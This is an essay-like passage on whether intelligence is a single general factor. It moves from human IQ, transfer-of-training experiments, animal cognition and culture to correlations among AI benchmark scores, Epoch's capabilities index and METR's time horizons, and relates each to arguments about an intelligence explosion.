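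Process overlap theory also holds that strength in one of the widely used processes cannot make up for weakness in another, according to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*. Suppose solving a puzzle requires someone to remember an intermediate result and ignore a distraction. If they have a 90% chance of remembering the result and an independent 30% chance of ignoring the distraction, they solve the puzzle 27% of the time. Perfect memory would raise that only to 30%. This is a small version of Chollet's bottleneck argument, but here the bottleneck is inside the mind, and a designer could remove it by improving the weaker process.

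In a reply to this theory, Deary and colleagues doubt that its processes explain anything. Scores on tests of working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, correlate so strongly with scores on reasoning tests that both may be measuring the same thing, so calling g a set of attention and memory processes might only rename it. They want evidence of what these processes are in the brain.

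The four explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone gets better at one tested skill.

| Explanation | Source of the correlations | Effect of improving one skill |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | One ability affects every test | Other scores rise only if the common ability has improved |
| Sampling | Tests use some of the same small abilities | Other scores rise if they use the small abilities that improved |
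| Mutualism | Abilities help one another develop | Related abilities rise later |
| Process overlap | Tests need some of the same processes | Other scores rise if the improved process was holding them back |

Researchers cannot distinguish between these predictions using scores from a single day, but they could by following children for years or by training people in one skill and testing them on others.

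### What an IQ score can measure

An IQ score compares a person with other people of about the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread, at 15. Slightly more than 2% of people therefore score above 130.

An IQ of 200 would correspond to a rank of about one in 76 billion, not to twice the intelligence of an average person. Only about eight billion people are alive. Test makers also choose the scale by convention. If they set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, someone who now scores 130 would score 700 for the same answers, which is 40% above average instead of 30%.

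So IQ cannot provide the units for an argument like Chalmers's, which compares percentage increases in intelligence. The psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested measuring g by how long people take to do very simple tasks. Time has a true zero, so one person can be twice as fast as another. But a machine that did simple tasks twice as fast might still be unable to solve a harder problem.

Because g summarises differences between people, it leaves out whatever they have in common. If everyone had equally good memories, memory would not contribute to g, however much people relied on it. If everyone were an exact copy of the mathematician John von Neumann, with the same education, g would disappear, though each copy could do everything he could. It therefore makes no sense to ask how much of one person's mind consists of g.

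IQ is also limited as a measure of change over time. In many countries during the twentieth century, performance on intelligence tests rose by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Reported average IQ hardly changed, because test makers kept resetting the average to 100. They would do the same if everyone became ten times better at every test, so even an intelligence explosion need not affect average IQ.

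From one generation to the next, people improved much more at abstract puzzles and at saying how two things are alike than at arithmetic or general knowledge, even though scores on all of these correlate within a generation. Flynn thought the gains reflected changes in what societies value and practise. He rejected the view that gains are "hollow" unless g itself rises, because differences between individuals and changes in a society need different explanations.

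A single change can sometimes help with many tasks. Astral Codex Ten says iodine supplements raised IQ by a few points across whole populations, and it counts both the supplements and writing as past intelligence explosions. But correcting a deficiency works only once.

### The argument from exceptional individuals

Chollet uses people with very high IQs as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes in the MIRI reply, Chollet argues that if the brain determined how well someone solves problems, such people would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". They do not, so he concludes that exceptional intelligence does not bring "proportionally exceptional power".

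Yudkowsky first quotes Scott Aaronson's response, which is just the names von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. All three solved problems that other people had failed to solve, but none took over the world, so these examples address only half of Chollet's claim.

The word "proportionally" is a problem because IQ has no units in which to compare intelligence with power, but Chollet's argument can still be put in terms of rank. Someone with an IQ of 160, which about one person in 30,000 reaches, is rarely among the most powerful one in 30,000. We should expect this whenever two things correlate imperfectly, even if intelligence matters a great deal. Suppose that IQ had a correlation of 0.5 with some measure of worldly success. People four standard deviations above average in IQ would then typically be two above average in success, and about one person in 44 does at least that well.

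Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. This is a fair warning against inferring intelligence from someone's achievements. It is less of a problem for Legg and Hutter's similar definition, since they compare agents in the same environments. Stalin's power depended partly on a party and a state that few other people have had a chance to control, and a fair comparison would give everyone the same starting position.

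Yudkowsky's main reply is that the differences between people are tiny compared with the differences between possible minds. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and it could not have contained much complex machinery that other brains lack. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the combination. Complex machinery must therefore be almost universal in a species that reproduces sexually. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with slightly different sizes and ornaments.

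Yudkowsky then asks why Chollet's argument would not apply to chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but that does not mean no human could walk on the Moon. AlphaGo Zero invented the strategy of Go alone and then beat the world's best players, which no person could have done. Chollet also suggests that people with very high IQs are more prone to some mental illnesses, as if minds were approaching a limit. Yudkowsky expects that exceptionally clever chimpanzees would also have more neurological disorders, but says this would not show that chimpanzees were near the limit of intelligence.

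These replies refute the inference that the human range sets a limit on machines. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine a world in which a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster, could achieve an enormous amount. Von Neumann would be no more impressive in that world than he was in ours, so we cannot tell from his career whether we live in it. The description of people as "one tiny little dot" among possible minds is a metaphor, and nobody has measured how much more a mind outside the dot could do.

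If Yudkowsky is right, g describes the differences, such as in health and education, that make people, who are slightly different copies of one design, better or worse at tests. That would also strengthen Chalmers's warning that correlations found among people need not hold among machines. We can't tell from human data whether the scores of AI models have a general factor of their own.

Yudkowsky also considers whether an individual can outdo a large group, because Chollet thinks that only civilisation as a whole can build superhuman AI. He cites a game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Kasparov's IQ was not exceptional by the standards of famous scientists, but he was exceptional at chess. A machine that was exceptional at designing AI systems might outpace a large research community in the same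 way, though designing AI systems, unlike playing chess, can require waiting for experiments.

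## Experiments on learning transfer, animals and culture

Explanations of g differ on how improving one ability affects a person's others. Psychologists have tested this since 1901 by training people on one task and measuring them on another. In near transfer, the gain carries over to a closely related task, as when someone who can drive one car drives a different one. In far transfer, it carries over to a very different task, as it would if learning Latin made people better at mathematics.

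Good concluded that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. For that to happen, each new machine has to improve on the last across all intellectual activities, including those unrelated to design. If practising one skill improved all the others, that would be a reason to expect such broad gains.

### Practice that stays where it is

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people guess the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. With long practice they became much better at this, but they improved less at guessing the areas of other shapes of similar size. The exception was someone who had noticed a tendency to guess too low and could correct for it whatever the shape. In another experiment, people practised marking every word containing both e and s on a page, and took tests of marking other words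 before and after.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two have elements in common, such as the habit of correcting for a tendency to guess low. But they measured how well people did on the new task, not how fast they could learn it. They acknowledged that training might fail to improve a second ability and still help people improve it faster. A seed AI would need this kind of gain because it has to improve its own ability to improve.

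Chess is a good test of whether years of hard thinking improve the mind. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated his experiment with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They used positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board. On the first try the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master's advantage disappeared.

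Chase and Simon's explanation is that a master sees a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. Short-term memory holds about five chunks. If each piece is a separate chunk for a beginner, the beginner can remember five pieces, while a master whose chunks contain four or five pieces can remember 20 or more. The players also put pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more, and Chase and Simon took these pauses to mark the boundaries between chunks. De Groot had found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players do but think of better ones, apparently because they recognise the position.

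Three players are a very small sample, and later studies corrected the result. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) collected experiments on chess, bridge, music, programming and other fields. In 49 of 55, experts remembered random material better than novices did. The correlation between expertise and memory for such material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for missing studies. Sala and Gobet attribute this to the few familiar groups that random boards contain by chance, since experts know more groups to look for. A master therefore keeps a small advantage on shuffled boards, but it still comes from knowledge of chess.

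### Brain training and its control groups

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Chess may make people cleverer, or clever people may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, tried to find out which by combining the results of experiments in which children learned chess, learned music or practised working-memory tasks.

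Compared with other children, trained children seemed to gain 0.34 standard deviations from chess, 0.16 from music and 0.12 from working-memory training. A gain of 0.34 would be about five points on the IQ scale.

These results, however, depend heavily on what the children in the control group were doing. Children in a passive control group carry on as usual, while those in an active control group take up some other new activity, so they get the same excitement and may equally expect to improve. When Sala and Gobet separated the two kinds of study, most of the far transfer disappeared in those with active control groups.

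| Training and outcome | Gain over passive controls | Gain over active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music, cognitive and school skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, reasoning and school skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Only one chess study had an active control group, and it found an effect of 0.10. Children given memory training got better at other memory tasks but not at reasoning. Their gain on the memory tasks shows that the training had an effect and that the method could detect it.

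Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report a larger analysis that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, with almost 22,000 participants, and also covered adults, video games and exercise games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections, and 0.00 when they used only active control groups and allowed for publication bias. Effects varied between kinds of training no more than expected by chance, so there is no sign that one kind works but is masked in the average by the others.

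Researchers disagree about whether active and passive controls give different results. A group led by Jacky Au found no meaningful difference, which would remove the main reason for discounting the larger effects. Gobet and Sala reply that Au's group combined meta-analyses that shared some studies, and mixed far transfer with near transfer, where placebo effects hardly matter. They also think researchers call too many control groups active. A laboratory in Padua reported medium to large effects from a memory exercise for older adults, but its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives, which few people would expect to improve their thinking. A study that compared the same exercise with a demanding visual search task found no far transfer. Gobet and Sala's reply seems strong, although they are defending their own meta-analyses.

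Some of the disagreement about far transfer is about how to define it. *Training Willpower* reviews 16 meta-analyses, of which ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. But it classes as far transfer an improvement in ignoring distractions after memory training, and those two skills are much closer than Latin and mathematics. Even near transfer can be hard to find. In *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, six trials in people with mild cognitive impairment gave an average near-transfer effect of 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.50.

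### A general ability that training does not raise

General ability can exist even though nobody has managed to train it. Height, for example, helps adults play basketball, although playing does not make them taller. Sala and Gobet say that general cognitive ability predicts success at chess, music, school and work. They deny only that practising any of these raises it.

The experiments count against the idea that gains spread because abilities help one another strongly and quickly. If that were so, children whose working memory improved would soon have reasoned better too, and they didn't. The studies could still have missed weaker effects that build up over a whole childhood.

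Training changes what a brain has learned but not its basic design. A machine that only practised AI research would be in a similar position to the trained children, so by analogy we might expect it to improve at AI research and not much else. Whether training on one task helps AI systems with others is a separate question, with its own evidence. No child in these experiments could redesign the way they learn, so the null results are a poor guide to what would happen if a machine did.

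### General factors in other animals

If g came only from people's schooling and the language used in most mental tests, it should not appear in other animals. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a general factor in mice, dogs, several primates and some birds, typically accounting for about 40% of the variation in performance. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report evidence of one in pigeons. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave a large set of tasks to cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, and found a general factor that accounted for only a small share of the variance.

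In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik judged the results from rodents and primates to be consistent with general intelligence, but added that researchers still had to show that the factor measures it. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* gives two reasons for doubt. Different combinations of tasks give different estimates, and the tasks may all depend on one simple mechanism, such as associative learning. An animal that quickly learns which colour means food will do well on any task that uses colours and food, even if the tasks look different to the experimenter.

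In a 2020 meta-analysis by Poirier and colleagues, the average of 555 correlations between tasks was only about 0.19, which is near the bottom of the range for the Wechsler test in the Scottish sample.

This is more consistent with a factor that explains 40% of the variance than it looks. If four tasks all correlate at 0.19, their leading component accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.19) / 4, or 39% of the variance. Even four unrelated tasks would give 25%. With 11 tests, as in the Wechsler, the correlations would have to average 0.34 to reach 40%. The same percentage can therefore reflect much weaker correlations in an animal study with few tasks than in a human study with many.

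Even a strong general factor within a species would not show how broad that species' abilities are, because g only describes differences within a sample, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out. Some octopuses might be better than others at every task in a test while all of them were very bad at most things people do.

### Toddlers, apes and mental modules

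In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right on tasks about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a tool. On social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a person's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third.

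If people had more of a single general ability than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from one another. These skills let children learn what others in their culture know, so an advantage that is narrow at age two can become broad by age 20. The comparison may have favored the children on the social tasks, because the testers were human. It also can't show what advantages in physical reasoning would have appeared later without help from culture.

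The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think much of the mind consists of such specialised skills, and that natural selection produced many separate mental programs, or modules, each for a problem our ancestors faced repeatedly. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards that have a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has a D, it has a 3 on the back". Usually fewer than a quarter get it right. Most people succeed when the cards show a drink and an age instead, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be old enough, although the logic is the same. Cosmides found a similar improvement with rules from invented cultures, so familiarity can't fully explain it. She and Tooby infer that people have a module for detecting cheats. Other psychologists credit a broader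 ability to reason about permission and obligation.

If they are right, human intelligence may be a poor example of a general ability that engineers could copy and enlarge. The usual reply is that people master tasks they didn't evolve to do, such as driving cars and flying aeroplanes, which Yudkowsky mentions in the MIRI reply. He also answers Chollet's question about a human brain in an octopus's body by imagining people controlling an octopus-shaped robot from a console. He expects they could learn to do this through deliberate effort, even if the part of the brain that controls movement could never adapt directly to eight limbs.

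Defenders of modules can say, probably correctly, that new tasks reuse old modules, as reading reuses those for vision and speech. But something still has to combine the right modules for a task that no ancestor met. Burkart and colleagues suggest that some modules develop automatically while others come from learning and practice. A chess master's chunks are learned. A mind can therefore consist largely of specialised parts and still have broad abilities, as long as it can keep making new parts. Much the same answer applies to LeCun's argument that AI should specialise.

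### How much intelligence lies in culture

Chollet argues that much of human intelligence lies outside the brain. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that people externalise their thinking when they write notes or computer programs, and that an intelligent agent therefore has no sharp boundary.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected much of the best evidence for a view like this in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He argues that people succeed because of cumulative culture, in which each generation copies what earlier ones worked out and adds a little. European explorers starved in parts of the Arctic where Inuit families lived. The explorers had brains as good as anyone's, but they did not know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothing, and could not work it all out in time. Henrich also argues that Tasmanians lost complex tools after rising seas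 cut them off from Australia, because too few people remained to keep difficult skills alive. Some archaeologists dispute that explanation.

The online essay *Limits to Learning* takes Henrich's ideas further, arguing that the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees is "small to none", and that people merely have an instinct to imitate. Hardly anyone would invent counting to a hundred on their own, though small children learn it easily. The Romans never came up with a number system like ours, although they were no less intelligent than we are.

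These examples show that culture matters enormously among people with similar brains. Testing whether brains matter too would require giving a chimpanzee a human culture, which psychologists have tried. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child. After years of training, she could say about four words. Chimpanzees' throats are badly suited to speech, but apes that learned signs instead never approached a child's command of language either. *Limits to Learning* itself holds that people evolved larger brains that absorb culture quickly. If so, an individual person differs from an individual chimpanzee in the ability to learn, which is a large part of what most people mean by intelligence.

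Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees also applies to Chollet's claim that context limits an individual's intelligence. Context limited chimpanzees too, and humans still became much smarter than chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky also argues that we can't infer how much of intelligence culture supplies from children who grow up without human company and cannot learn language later. The part of the brain that handles vision needs light during childhood to develop properly, but the ability to see isn't stored in the light. Almost every child in our evolutionary past grew up around people who talked, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them.

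This is convincing about the children, but the comparison with chimpanzees has a weakness. Yudkowsky measures the gap by rockets and nuclear weapons, which took much more than a human brain to develop. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, nearly all of that time without writing. A somewhat better brain eventually made an enormous difference, but only after knowledge had accumulated for a very long time.

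*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) uses "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, including with tools. Human intelligence has hardly changed in recorded history, while techne has grown enormously. Yudkowsky's example of rockets is evidence of a gap in techne, and the four words Viki learned are better evidence of a gap in intelligence.

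### A machine that has read the library

An AI system that already holds most written knowledge does not have to repeat those 300,000 years. Its further progress depends on how much it can still learn from the written record and how much it has to learn from new experience.

*Limits to Learning* predicts that such a machine would soon run short of things to imitate and then have to learn by trial and error, as people do. According to the essay, AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience in days because a program can produce unlimited data by playing Go against itself. Most of the world offers nothing similar. On this view, machines should advance quickly in fields where they can generate and check their own data, and slowly elsewhere. Chollet is closer to this view than his essay suggests. When Fridman asked him whether ability at a specific kind of task could grow exponentially,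 he said it was probably possible to some extent.

Yudkowsky agrees that every learner needs some experience, but he objects that nobody has shown the amount to be large, and that an AI might need three days where a person needs three decades. He also points out that human civilisation had no one to imitate and taught itself, in a sense by self-play, as Go programs have. He therefore sees no strong reason why a machine could not do the same with scientific reasoning. The comparison with Go is loose, because civilisation had to learn from the real world, where one failed attempt at growing a crop can take a year.

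Henrich's view of culture also gives a reason to expect rapid progress. If a group's knowledge grows with the number of minds in it and with how well they learn from one another, machines that can copy themselves have a large advantage. A scientist who studies for 25 years and works for 40 spends almost two-fifths of that time learning what others already know, and much of her knowledge is lost when she dies. A copy of a machine starts with everything the original has learned. Yudkowsky similarly says that Chollet's evidence about slow scientific progress comes from brains that have to start from scratch in every generation.

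A million copies of an AI might still achieve less than a million different people. *Limits to Learning* describes cultural evolution as a process in which many individuals try different things and the next generation imitates only the best. Identical copies would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Developers could give them different instructions or experiences, but how much variety that would produce is an empirical question.

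Chollet wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who can use only computers, not new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. This would be about right if 2% of the original research time was spent waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up, because 1 / (0.02 + 0.98 / 1,000) is about 48. If half the time was spent waiting, progress would speed up by a factor of just under 2.

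## Correlations among the benchmark scores of AI models

Chalmers warned that correlations found among people need not hold among artificial systems. Researchers can now check this because developers have released thousands of large language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write programs and do many other tasks. Several studies treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Scores on different benchmarks mostly correlate positively, often more strongly than people's test scores do.

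### Models as test-takers

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found several abilities instead of one. It analysed how 29 models performed on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and factor analysis gave three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), prediction of the next word in a text (31%) and reasoning (17%). Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so a change that helps one ability may harm another. However, the three factors did not fit the data well, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies.

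Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

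Part of the difference comes from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired or distracted, so chance affected their scores less. None measured spatial ability, which is a standard part of human test batteries. Three of the 12 scores came from multiple-choice questions about general or professional knowledge, and these three correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test.

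*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. A single weighted average of the scores captured nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages together captured about 97%. The second average emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly programming.

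Newer data give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

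Whether there is one factor or three depends partly on which tests and models researchers choose, and the *ADELE technical blog* criticises these studies for using test sets that don't cover all the relevant abilities. The one-factor and three-factor results also conflict less than they seem to. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51 in Burnell and colleagues' study, and when psychologists find correlated factors in people, they usually explain the correlation by a more general factor, g.

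### Age, size and shared training

Comparing models from different years would produce a general factor even if their skills were otherwise unrelated. Suppose coding and essay-writing scores don't correlate among models of the same year, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. If developers raise the average score on both by 10 points a year, the scores will correlate at 0.89 across models from five successive years. If a school gave the same tests to children aged five to fifteen, nearly all the scores would correlate for the same reason. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people of about the same age. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks covering many years give higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

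Size has a similar effect. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them can usually learn more. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with Ilić and Gignac's general factor, with the fastest gains below about 10 billion parameters. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), size accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in that factor.

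Developers also train their models on much of the same text and copy one another's methods. A model that has learned more of that text will score higher in history, medicine and law. Ilić and Gignac therefore call their factor "artificial general ability", to leave open whether it measures intelligence (how well a model deals with something new) or achievement (what it has already learned).

These confounds weaken the comparison with g, but scale still matters to an intelligence explosion because developers can increase it. Ruan and colleagues compared models within families, meaning models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. In each family, every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training raised the general component by about the same amount.

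This is closer to an experiment than most of the evidence about g, because the developer increased the computing power while keeping the training method the same. It suggests that if a machine found a way to get more out of the same computing power, its successors would improve at many tasks, not just at designing AI systems. *Sloth* similarly models a few underlying skills that depend on an AI model's size and the amount of training text, though some model families use these resources much better than others.

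### How Epoch's index works

Epoch combines benchmark scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

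Nobody can observe C, D or α, so a computer starts with a guess for each and adjusts them until the formula predicts the real scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, because developers rarely test old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones.

The method can still compare two models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A scored 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scored 50% on a hard one. A third model scored 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, the third model is one unit above the easy benchmark and two units below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore three units above the easy one, and B is three units more capable than A.

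The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the public index, which has no maximum, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model from 2024) to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

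For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation between models on average. This is a good fit for an index that gives each model a single number, since the benchmarks cover subjects as different as mathematics, video and computer use. A developer could raise a model's index by training it for particular benchmarks. To check whether this had happened, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that AI companies report with ones they don't. Models seemed slightly more capable on the reported ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

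### What the first dimension leaves out

Epoch AI's follow-up analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for patterns that the index misses. The first component accounted for about half of the variance in the data behind the index. A second, much weaker component was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks in which an AI agent carries out a series of actions, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

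The large first component has two possible explanations, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

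Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. Epoch thinks the large sums that companies spend on training data for particular industries may be better evidence, because companies would need to spend less if skills transferred easily. Some transfer clearly happens, since early language models learned from ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

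In a deep world, a machine that improved the underlying ability of its successors would make them better at medicine and law as well as AI research. In a contingent world, the gains would spread only to fields where someone had provided data and tests, as with Drexler's AI services.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the index could at first miss an intelligence explosion that began in AI research alone. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low even if they are very capable in their own field.

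### Time horizons in different fields

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, uses a different measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time skilled people need for it, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR assumes that

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

where h is the model's horizon, t is the length of the task, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's software tasks β is typically about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon then succeeds at about 35% of two-hour tasks and 65% of half-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs tasks of about 12 minutes, so the same model has an 80% horizon only a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

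These figures come mainly from software and AI research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons in other fields from existing benchmarks, many of which had only rough data on how long the tasks take people. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by clicking and typing. In one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in 75% of the failures its creators examined, which suggests that one weak skill can limit performance on a whole class of tasks.

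Growth rates also varied, with horizons doubling about every three months on contest mathematics and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. At these rates, the mathematics horizon would grow a hundredfold in the time the self-driving one took to double. Computer use was improving about as fast as programming but was roughly two years behind. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it could only study fields with suitable benchmarks. These mostly exclude management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

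The time horizon measure doesn't work in some fields. One Google model correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos 30 to 60 minutes long. Length makes little difference because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it. Extrapolating to a 50% success rate would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but that would not mean the model could do 1,000 minutes of skilled work.

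Epoch AI reports that the same generation of models completed little more than 40% of some simple computer tasks that take people a median of under two minutes, but could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. A single horizon for these models would have to average over horizons of minutes on some tasks and days on others. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and points out that the date when AI research becomes fully automated will probably depend on the last skills that AI systems acquire. An average horizon could double many times without those skills improving enough for full automation.

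### Ten abilities from human tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give a more detailed picture of uneven ability. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and test each with tasks based on psychologists' tests of people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

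| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A person with this profile could pass a calculus exam but would not remember it the next day. In people, this combination usually indicates brain damage, but a model can have it because its training stops before anyone starts using it.

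The total also depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could score nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything, and doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. Models can partly make up for missing memory by keeping external notes or rereading long records of earlier work. Reynolds regards this as faking memory, but for AI research it matters only whether the notes work.

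*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averaging the abilities differently, so that very weak ones count for more. One way is to take the square root of each ability score, average the roots and square the result. This gives GPT-4 15% and GPT-5 49%, so GPT-5's total is more than three times GPT-4's instead of about twice, although neither model's answers have changed. Multiplying the ten scores together would give both models zero, because neither can store memories. The right rule depends on how far strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another, which differs from task to task.

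### The same progress on three scales

On a graph, the growth of AI ability looks steady by Epoch's index but explosive by METR's horizon. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, another Epoch page, gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, an index of 125.8. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is at 150. The index began rising faster in the spring of 2024 and has climbed fairly steadily since then, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the data that METR (2026) published for its Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes, which is 61 times as long.

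A 61-fold increase is just under six doublings, and the index rose by 24.2 points over the same period, so four points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. The following table uses this rounded rate for seven imaginary models released at equal intervals. The last column shows their scores on a benchmark that a model with an index of 138 would get half right.

| Model | Index | Horizon in minutes | Benchmark score |
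|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 3.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 130 | 7 | 12% |
| 3 | 134 | 14 | 27% |
| 4 | 138 | 28 | 50% |
| 5 | 142 | 56 | 73% |
| 6 | 146 | 112 | 88% |
| 7 | 150 | 224 | 95% |

The same seven models, in the same order, show a different pattern of progress on each measure. Progress is steady on the index and exponential on the horizon, where the last model adds more minutes than all the earlier improvements combined. On the benchmark, progress speeds up and then slows down, as if the models were approaching a limit.

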